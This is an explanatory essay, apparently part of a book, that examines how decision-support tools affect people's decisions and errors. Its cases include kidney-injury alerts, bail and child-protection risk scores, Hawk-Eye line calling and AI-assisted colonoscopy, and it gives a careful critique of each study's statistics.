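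Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half the patients, chosen at random, a message appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. The message gave the creatinine results and a link to suitable tests, but no advice specific to the patient. For the other half, the software only recorded when it would have shown the message.

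The alert slightly changed what doctors did. They recorded the injury for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% without it, and they ordered slightly more urine tests and intravenous fluids. But the patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or seen their injury worsen. The relative risk was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), which makes a large benefit unlikely.

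At the two hospitals that did not train doctors, however, more patients died in the alert group.

| Deaths within 14 days | With the alert | Without the alert | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | not reported |

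Wilson and colleagues thought chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk to 1.58 but did not remove the difference. The death rate without the alert also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so it was not unusually low.

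But the figure of three in 1,000 is valid only if the researchers had decided in advance to look at non-teaching hospitals. Before the alerts began at the two sites, they wrote into the protocol a plan to compare the hospitals with one another, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those splits will often show a striking difference by luck. The planned test of whether the alert's effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals gave a probability of about 5%, which is much weaker evidence.

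Another reason to suspect chance is that the overall death rates in the two groups were the same, so fewer deaths at the teaching hospitals offset the excess at the non-teaching hospitals. The alert group had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, and about 28 fewer at the teaching hospitals, than it would have had at the death rates of the patients without alerts. If the alert caused the extra deaths, it may also have prevented a similar number at the teaching hospitals, although the evidence for that is weaker. It would be odd for a message with no specific advice to do both.

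The researchers also looked for a cause and did not find one. Extra fluids can harm patients with failing kidneys, but fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did medicines or referrals to kidney specialists. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson writes that the team reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found common causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis, with no pattern that distinguished the alert group. This is consistent with chance, but also with a harm that has several causes. Doctors might have neglected something more important while dealing with the alert, or felt obliged to act when waiting would have been better.

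Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating", which seems right, but in the same article they write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which the evidence doesn't establish. In his essay, Wilson says more carefully that the assumption may have been wrong in some cases. The assumption mattered because an ethics board had relied on it to let the researchers enrol patients without their consent. Wilson also points out that a hospital can switch on an alert like this with hardly any oversight, but may struggle to get permission to test it.

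Later evidence suggests that alerts have little effect on deaths. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies, including Wilson's. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.03. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to have dialysis, though Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low. Doctors may have treated dangerously ill patients in time, or they may have treated patients who would have recovered anyway. The injury was less likely to get worse where alerts came with recommendations for care, but few studies measured this.

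*Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, by Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, used a different method to study alerts in Wales. Most alerts there appear when creatinine has risen by more than 50%. Patients with a rise of 49% are much like patients with a rise of 51%, but far fewer of them trigger an alert, so comparing patients on either side of the 50% threshold is almost as good as assigning alerts at random. Hospitals recorded the injury about six percentage points more often when there was an alert. Deaths within a year were 1.3 points higher, with an interval from 3.1 points lower to 4.7 points higher. Xie and colleagues conclude that the alerts had no effect on survival, but the interval is also consistent with alerts saving two or three lives per 100 patients.

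Kidney alerts have looked better in non-randomised studies than in randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial in China, lists ten non-randomised studies in its introduction. Seven of these reported better outcomes for patients, such as fewer deaths or shorter hospital stays. The results of the three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. Many of the non-randomised studies compared patients before and after an alert was introduced, so they have the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of electronic prescribing.

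### Alert fatigue

Wilson's team considered whether the doctors had stopped paying attention because of alert fatigue, the tendency to disregard even important alerts when there are so many. The software generated 226,316 kidney alerts during the trial, or about 37 per patient, including the ones it did not display. Half of the patients had alerts that reached seven or more clinicians. The same doctors were also receiving warnings about drug interactions and sepsis.

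If nine out of ten alerts repeat what a doctor already knows, she will start to close them without reading, and eventually she will close one that matters. This alert fatigue causes the opposite of a commission error, because the doctor ignores good advice instead of following bad advice. In the accounting used for the flight experiment, it raises *s*_R, the error rate when the advice is right, so the advice removes fewer errors.

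A new alert can also cause errors unrelated to what it warns about. If frequent kidney alerts make doctors quicker to dismiss allergy warnings, some patients will receive drugs they are allergic to. A study that counted only missed kidney injuries would report an improvement, but a trial that counts deaths from all causes can detect such harm if it is large enough.

The kidney trial is not in itself good evidence of alert fatigue. The alert changed what doctors did, and its effect did not fade during the trial. The number of other alerts also did not explain the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals. But the number of alerts a doctor receives is only a rough guide to whether she still reads them, so this last result does not rule out alert fatigue, although NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, concluded that it did.

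Penda's staff ran into the problem while designing AI Consult. In early tests, red alerts appeared whenever an officer left out part of the patient's history. Many of these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have taken too much time, so Penda raised the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert made the tool recheck the unfinished notes, which could set off another. Officers got stuck in a cycle of pop-ups that made no clinical sense.

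Reducing false alarms was not enough to make officers respond. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The share was about the same among officers without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. This was partly because the system was slow and alerts often arrived too late to be useful. Penda made it faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they compared with the others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among officers with the tool but stayed at 40% among the rest. The 13% fall in treatment errors comes from this later period. In the first month, the fall was only 4% and could have been due to chance. A hospital that buys similar software without the coaching may get results closer to those of the first month.

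Designers can reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, but someone might have needed any alert they remove. Penda's yellow alerts are a compromise, since they are visible but do not interrupt. Njeri found the boy's heart defect because she read one, but an officer in a busier clinic, or on a worse day, might have left it unopened.

### From fewer errors to healthier patients

In both Kenya and the kidney trial, clinicians improved on some measure of their work, but their patients' health did not clearly improve. One reason is that most errors do no lasting harm. Alastair Denniston, a researcher on the Kenyan trial, told the University of Birmingham that many patients in primary care have conditions that get better on their own. By the standard of the 2025 study, more than half of the visits without the tool contained a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients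 in the trial.

With figures like these, even a real reduction in errors will hardly change the rate of treatment failure. Suppose that the tool prevents seven treatment errors in every 100 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and that one such error in 50 leads to treatment failure. The tool would then prevent 0.14 failures per 100 visits, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.86%. The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall to 1.0%. Bilal Mateen, another of its researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

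Trials also miss some benefits because they appear after follow-up ends or outside what the trial measures. If Njeri had diagnosed a cold and sent the boy home, his fever might well have gone within 14 days, and the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

Among patients with kidney injury, deaths were common enough for a trial to detect a worthwhile change, but recognising the injury may not help much when doctors have few proven ways to treat it. Wilson and colleagues note that no treatment has been shown to limit acute kidney injury in general, so an alert can correct a doctor's oversight without improving the patient's prospects. Software that detects a problem is most likely to help where an effective treatment exists and clinicians would not otherwise have started it in time.

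## Risk scores in courts and child protection

The Swedish researchers could count missed tumours because they followed every woman in the trial, whatever the radiologist had decided. Researchers who study bail can't count every mistake this way. If a judge releases a defendant who then misses a court date, the mistake goes on record. But nobody finds out if the judge detains a defendant who would have come back, because someone in jail can't skip court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decision determines which cases can be labelled right or wrong.

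### An example with 100 defendants

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases without a risk score, releases 60 defendants and detains 40. Twelve of the 60 fail to return, so the judge made at least 12 errors. Between none and all of the 40 detained defendants would have returned, so the total is between 12 and 52 errors. The judge then hears 100 similar cases with a score and releases 65 defendants, of whom 13 fail to return. The total is now between 13 and 48 errors.

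| Per 100 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and failed to return | 12 | 13 |
| Released and returned | 48 | 52 |
| Detained, would have failed to return | unknown | unknown |
| Detained, would have returned | unknown | unknown |

The two ranges overlap too much to be useful. Comparing failure rates among the released defendants doesn't help either, because the rate is 20% in both groups.

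Assigning the score at random solves part of the problem, because the groups with and without the score should then contain about the same number, *R*, of people who would return if released. The judge needlessly detained *R* − 48 people without the score and *R* − 52 with it. *R* is unknown, but the difference is four whatever its value. The score therefore led to one more missed court date and four fewer needless detentions, a net change of −3 errors per 100 defendants. The method can show only this net change, not the total number of errors or how many the score removed and how many it added.

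### The Dane County experiment

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for each case from the defendant's age and criminal history. It rates the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

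The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the experiment to estimate errors in the way just described. They count a signature bond as an error if police rearrested the defendant for a new crime, and cash bail as an error if the defendant would have avoided rearrest on a signature bond. The method needs three assumptions:

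- The last digit has to be as good as random. This is easy to believe, because prosecutors could not see which number was coming next.
- The score has to affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant about a high score, and frightened him into behaving, would break this assumption.
- Seeing scores in some cases must not change the judge's decisions in others. The researchers used only each defendant's first case to make this more plausible. But a judge who learned from the scores which defendants were risky could apply the lesson in every case, and the experiment would then understate the score's effect.

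| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, rearrested | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation a little more often when the judge saw it, but the judge set cash bail about equally often either way. The estimate from the counts is just under two fewer errors per 100 cases with the score (95% confidence interval, 9.0 fewer to 5.5 more). After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change. They call their estimates relatively precise, but unless the adjustment narrowed the interval greatly, the score could still have moderately reduced or increased errors.

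The formula never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. When the judge granted a signature bond against the recommendation, the defendant's later record shows whether cash bail would have been needless. When the judge set cash bail against a recommendation to release, the record doesn't show what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Following the formula would have led to significantly more needless cash bail, without a clear reduction in rearrests among the people released.

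Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score alone is less accurate than the judge. For new crimes this is a little too strong, because their test favours the judge only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond that ends in rearrest. With equal weights, the test doesn't show which is better. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the corresponding minimum ratios for missed court dates (1.63) and violent crime (0.35). No weighting they tried, from 0.01 to 100, favoured the score. Part of the score's disadvantage may come from the threshold at which the formula recommends bail, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better.

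These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. In January 2020, the county began printing the scores for all eligible defendants in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), came out four years later.

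### When judges override the score

A second way around the selective labels problem is to compare judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the strict judge releases 60, and nine fail to return to court. The lenient judge also sees 100 and releases 80, of whom 17 fail to return. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 20 more, then eight of those 20 failed to return and 12 came back. This gives an estimate of how half the defendants the strict judge detained would have behaved if released. The method is weakest for the riskiest defendants, because even lenient judges release few of them.

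In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions made in an American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, along with other reports on the defendant. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode its recommendation, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it.

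This seems to conflict with the Dane County result, where the judge did at least as well as the score, but that result comes from one judge, who may have been unusually good, and from a formula that was unusually harsh by that judge's standards. The two studies also measure different things. Angelova and her co-authors compare overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. The judges in their study had the score throughout, so the results don't show whether they made fewer errors with it than without it.

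### Kentucky's mandatory scores

Megan Stevenson studied what changed in Kentucky after the state required judges to consider a risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) summarise the research on such scores as finding either no effect on detention or a much smaller fall than the sharp and lasting one reformers expected. They attribute this largely to how unevenly judges followed the scores. They also describe Alex Albright's study of Kentucky, which found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

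A before-and-after study of detention rates also has to measure missed court dates and new crimes, because a change in detention alone doesn't show whether a court is making fewer errors. Detaining ten fewer people per 100 removes ten errors if all ten return for trial, but adds ten if they all disappear.

The recommendation may affect judges separately from the score. In later work on a natural experiment, Albright found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Judges' behaviour changed even where the predictions of risk had stayed the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright suggests that a mistake has less serious consequences for the judge when there is a recommendation. This makes sense because a recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame for the more visible kind of mistake. If a judge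 releases someone who goes on to commit a crime, newspapers may report it, but they cannot report that a detained person would have returned to court.

### A fault in Allegheny County's tool

Child protection agencies face a similar problem. A worker who takes a call about possible abuse or neglect has to decide whether to send an investigator. If nobody visits, the agency may never learn what was happening in the home.

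In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its call workers a tool that summarises a family's records as a score from 1 to 20. One of the tool's two models predicts whether the county will remove a child from the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

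The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding, among others, calls that the law requires the county to investigate.

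The tool changed which reports workers investigated. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted the tool, but afterwards it investigated more of the high-scoring ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label by the recalculated score, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the children's cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. In a 2022 version of the study, Chouldechova and her co-authors call decisions that depart from a mistaken score "corrective overrides".

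The workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the tool understated a high risk, even by a wide margin, workers investigated about as often as when it displayed the risk correctly, so they seem to have made few omission errors. They showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and even there they investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label.

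This comparison measures workers' decisions against the tool's own corrected score, which is only a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a worker was right. The results of investigations are better evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to no services fell from 63% before the tool was introduced to 56% afterward. This suggests that workers were choosing better which cases to investigate. However, other things may have changed over those years, and the figures exclude children whom nobody visited.

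### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, also followed those children, using a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For some households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child within two years. The score was based on the family's history and did not include the new allegation. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

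The researchers linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm.

| | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Admissions with a diagnosis of maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
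| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The 21% fall in injuries highlighted in the abstract just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The result for the harm index is significant, but Grimon and Mills had registered its six components in advance, not the index itself. They had not planned the analysis of the worst 1% either. All six components fell, which is encouraging, but less so than six independent results would be, because one hospital visit can count towards several components.

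Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had access to the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. But they seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the allegation. The teams' notes support this a little, since teams wrote about siblings, custody and the timing of events more often when they had the score.

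The effect may be smaller than the estimate. Suppose that, for every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate five they would have left alone and leave alone five they would have investigated. To lower average harm by 0.05 standard deviations, each such swap would have to prevent a full standard deviation of harm. That is about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. If the teams swapped 15 children in every 100, which is half of their investigations, each swap would have to prevent a third of a standard deviation.

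Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than workers who had the score. Grimon and Mills state in their abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the difference in children's health was not statistically significant. There was clearer evidence that the algorithm would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

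### Can people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Green argues that governments should stop treating human review as a safeguard because he considers it unreliable. He thinks that promising a person will check each decision also does harm, by making it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm improves people's decisions, and to win public approval, before they use it. The policies he criticises include some for the Allegheny tool.

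De-Arteaga and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from the same tool. They write that people can help guard against wrong scores and that their results show the risks of full automation. The disagreement is partly about how much to expect from people. Workers still investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken label, so they were not a reliable safeguard, as Green would point out, but an automatic rule would have investigated all of them. When workers departed from the score, they did not always correct an error, since they also chose not to investigate 29% of the cases that deserved the label.

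Whether people can catch a tool's mistake probably depends most on the kind of mistake. In Allegheny, the tool read some records as zeros, but workers could see the correct records on their computers and had just heard the call. A judge has no such way to see that a correctly calculated risk score is wrong about a particular defendant, because the score predicts something that hasn't happened yet. People may be fairly good at noticing when a score doesn't fit the facts in front of them, but poor at predicting better than a score that does. That would explain both how the Allegheny workers did and why 90% of judges made things worse with their overrides. It also fits the laboratory finding that people need some idea of the right answer before they can recognise a bad one.

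Other conditions in Allegheny may have helped. The workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and the tool gave them a number with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded workers not to look at the original records. In Colorado, the workers discussed each family as a group and knew that the score left out the new allegation, so they knew clearly what they could add. A judge usually decides alone, and has more reason to fear one kind of mistake than the other. Neither child-protection study varied these conditions experimentally, so we don't know which of them mattered.

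### Disputes about what an error is

Errors are harder to define in bail decisions than in the prescribing experiment, where nobody disputed that the drug was dangerous. Even the law varies on what a judge should try to prevent. According to Imai and colleagues, Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider both missed court dates and new crimes, while New York tells them to consider only missed court dates. Detaining a man who will certainly return to court but may well commit another crime could be correct in Arizona and an error in New York.

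These studies also judge decisions in hindsight, so some of what they count as error is uncertainty that better judgement can't remove. Suppose ten defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court. Releasing them all will produce about three errors, and detaining them all will produce about seven. Even with good information, the judge can't avoid both kinds of error, because nothing distinguishes the three from the seven at the time. Choosing between three missed court dates and seven needless detentions requires a view on how bad each is. In Dane County, that view also determines whether the evidence favours the judge over the score.

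Cash bail doesn't always prevent new crime. Of the 238 Dane County defendants given cash bail when the judge did not have the risk score, 53 were later rearrested for a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been rearrested on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the rearrest. They acknowledge that a fuller definition would consider the outcomes under both decisions, but it would need stronger assumptions.

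The child-protection scores predict whether the agency will remove a child from home. If caseworkers in the past removed children from some families too readily, a score that predicts their decisions perfectly will repeat the mistake, and a worker who departs from it may be right. Hospital records avoid this circularity, but they omit the harm that an unnecessary investigation can do to a family. In the Colorado trial, workers without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap almost disappeared when workers had the score. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. If the change is real, the score spared some families a frightening visit, a benefit the index of harm does not count.

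## How people's own mistakes change once a system is in use

The judges and caseworkers in those studies saw a score before they decided. Hawk-Eye, the camera system that professional tennis tournaments began using to review line calls in 2006, ruled on a ball only after an umpire had made a call and a player had objected. The umpires' mistakes still changed, even though they got no advice from the system. Experiments on automation bias would not detect such a change, because they test how people respond to advice.

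### Umpires under review

Hawk-Eye's cameras track the ball, and a computer calculates where it bounced, with an average error of 3.6 mm. Broadcasters used the system before players could appeal to it. When players were allowed to challenge calls, each could make two or three unsuccessful challenges per set. After each challenge, a large screen showed the stadium the bounce, and Hawk-Eye's ruling replaced the umpire's.

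*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) compares 109 men's singles matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 matches in which they could. Cameras recorded every bounce in both periods, so the researchers knew whether each ball was in or out. They had to infer the umpires' calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the umpires must have missed it. For the later matches, the researchers also used a record of the challenges, because otherwise a mistake that Hawk-Eye had corrected would look like a correct call.

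Before review was introduced, the umpires were wrong on 0.6% of all bounces, but on 13.9% of those within 100 mm of a line. With review, the rate on these close balls fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%. This fall applies only to close balls, although Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) describes it as a fall in the overall mistake rate. Once the researchers control for differences between points, such as the speed of the ball, the fall could be due to chance.

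The change in the kind of mistake is clearer. When a ball landed within 20 mm of a line, umpires called it in 42.8% of the time before review and 49.0% with it. The paper's figures imply roughly these error rates:

| Balls within 20 mm of a line | Before review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, but umpire called it in | 25% | 34% |
| Landed in, but umpire called it out | 40% | 36% |
| All | 33% | 35% |

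Serves account for the rise in total errors on very close balls. Umpires misjudged 32% of very close serves before review was introduced and about 39% afterward. Their error rate on other very close shots fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. On balls landing 20 to 100 mm from the line, they made about two fewer mistakes per 100, both on serves and on other shots. Almog and colleagues suggest that umpires were already watching serves as closely as they could, because they know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. On other shots, they could still improve by paying more attention.

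### The cost of being overruled

Almog and colleagues think umpires came to fear wrongly calling a ball out more than failing to call one that was out. If an umpire misses an out ball and a player successfully challenges, the player wins the point, which is the correct result. But if an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play has already stopped and nobody can restart the rally. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either choice may infuriate one of the players in front of a crowd. An umpire who isn't sure therefore has a reason to let play continue.

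To estimate how much umpires disliked being overruled, the researchers built a model in which a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0. If Hawk-Eye overturns a call, the umpire gets 1 for the correct result plus *c*, a negative number representing the embarrassment. Umpires in the model also choose how closely to watch, and watching more closely takes effort.

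The researchers first estimated the burden of that effort from the umpires' accuracy before review, when nobody could overrule them. They then held this burden fixed and calculated which values of *c* would explain the umpires' calls after review was introduced. The calculation also used how often players challenged mistakes, which was 45% of the time for balls wrongly called out and 42% for balls wrongly called in. This gave a *c* of −1.37 for an overturned "out" call and −0.90 for an overturned "in" call. Having an "out" call overturned was therefore worth −0.37, which is worse than an uncorrected mistake. Having an "in" call overturned was worth 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero.

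This is the basis for the paper's statement that umpires "cared 37% more" about wrongly calling balls out, but the 37% applies only to calls that Hawk-Eye overturned. Players challenged fewer than half of the wrong "out" calls, so umpires' aversion to making one rose by about 17% on average. The model also can't test whether embarrassment was the cause, because it assumes that umpires minded the two mistakes equally before review and that the balls were no easier or harder to judge afterwards. Any other change in the umpires' calls therefore goes into its estimate of *c*.

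Learning is a plausible alternative explanation. Before review, umpires were much more likely to call a good ball out than to miss a ball that was just out. Almog and colleagues cite research showing that people see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is, which would make some good balls look long. Umpires may have corrected for this illusion once the big screen showed them their mistakes. The two error rates were nearly equal with review, as we would expect if they had. The shift also took more than a year to develop fully, which fits learning, though umpires could have needed that long to discover which mistakes caused the worst arguments. Learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because umpires made more mistakes on close serves with review, and correcting a bias should have reduced them.

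Better records could explain part of the rise in uncalled out balls, but not the fall in good balls called out. The researchers' rules would miss an uncalled out ball if the player who hit it lost the point within the next two shots. With review, the opponent could challenge, which would put the mistake on record. The study also had no control group, because nearly all the tournaments in the later period used review. A senior official told the researchers that the umpire pool had stayed stable and that nobody had instructed the umpires to call more balls in.

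Review also let players have many of the umpires' mistakes corrected. Out of 100 balls within 100 mm of a line, umpires got about 14 wrong before review was introduced and 13 afterwards. At the challenge rates in the study, Hawk-Eye would overturn five or six of those 13, leaving about seven. Review therefore roughly halved the mistakes that stood, even though umpires got worse at judging the closest serves.

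### Wimbledon without line judges

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling, so technology now made the calls instead of reviewing them. The chair umpire remained as a backup. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that someone accidentally switched the system off during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal.

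The system was off for three points before anyone noticed. On one of them, Kartal hit a ball clearly past the baseline, and no call came. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped the match and had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova would have won the game on that point but ended up losing the game, although she won the match. She said Helwerth later told her he had thought the ball was out. He could have called it himself, as he had on the two previous points. The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed he hadn't seen the ball well enough, and said two other officials should have told him the system was down.

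Bolton blamed human error and said the technology had worked "optimally". A person did make the mistake, but nobody could have made it while line judges were on court, so it counts as an error that electronic calling added. One incident can't show whether electronic calling made more mistakes than the line judges had, but that seems unlikely given how often umpires misjudged the closest balls.

The club removed the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking by hand, which prevents the same accident but not other failures. In June 2026, a fault in the line-calling system stopped play on every court at the Wimbledon qualifying tournament, the second disruption that week, according to *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026), a Reuters report in the Saudi newspaper Arriyadiyah.

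### Doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas doctors miss, so clinics track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Among similar patients, a lower rate means more missed adenomas.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000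 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

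The comparison was not randomised, and the earlier and later patients differed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but for more than a third of patients the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination.

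The workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left room for patients on waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways that the study didn't record.

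### A baseline that moves

A hospital that began collecting data only after the software arrived would see a detection rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and would conclude that AI helped doctors find adenomas in about three more patients per 100. But with AI, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 than the same doctors had found before they had the software. Either difference could be due to chance. They point in opposite directions because the doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen.

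The right comparison depends on why the detection rate without AI fell. If doctors searched less carefully because they had become used to the software, part of its apparent benefit only made up for a decline it had caused. In that case, patients as a group were worse off, since doctors found adenomas in 24.0% of all examinations in the second period, with and without AI combined. But if crowded clinics or different patients lowered the rate, they would have affected examinations with AI too, and it would be fair to compare the two groups within the second period. The Polish figures fit both explanations.

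Randomised trials can have the same problem. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, and suggest that some of this gain may be due to worse performance in the control groups. Random assignment doesn't undo the effects of doctors' earlier AI use. No one has shown that earlier use worsened performance in those control groups, and it would matter little where doctors had hardly used the software. Trials can also understate a tool's benefit, as may have happened in Kenya if clinical officers without the tool were still using what they had learned from it.

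### Follow-up studies

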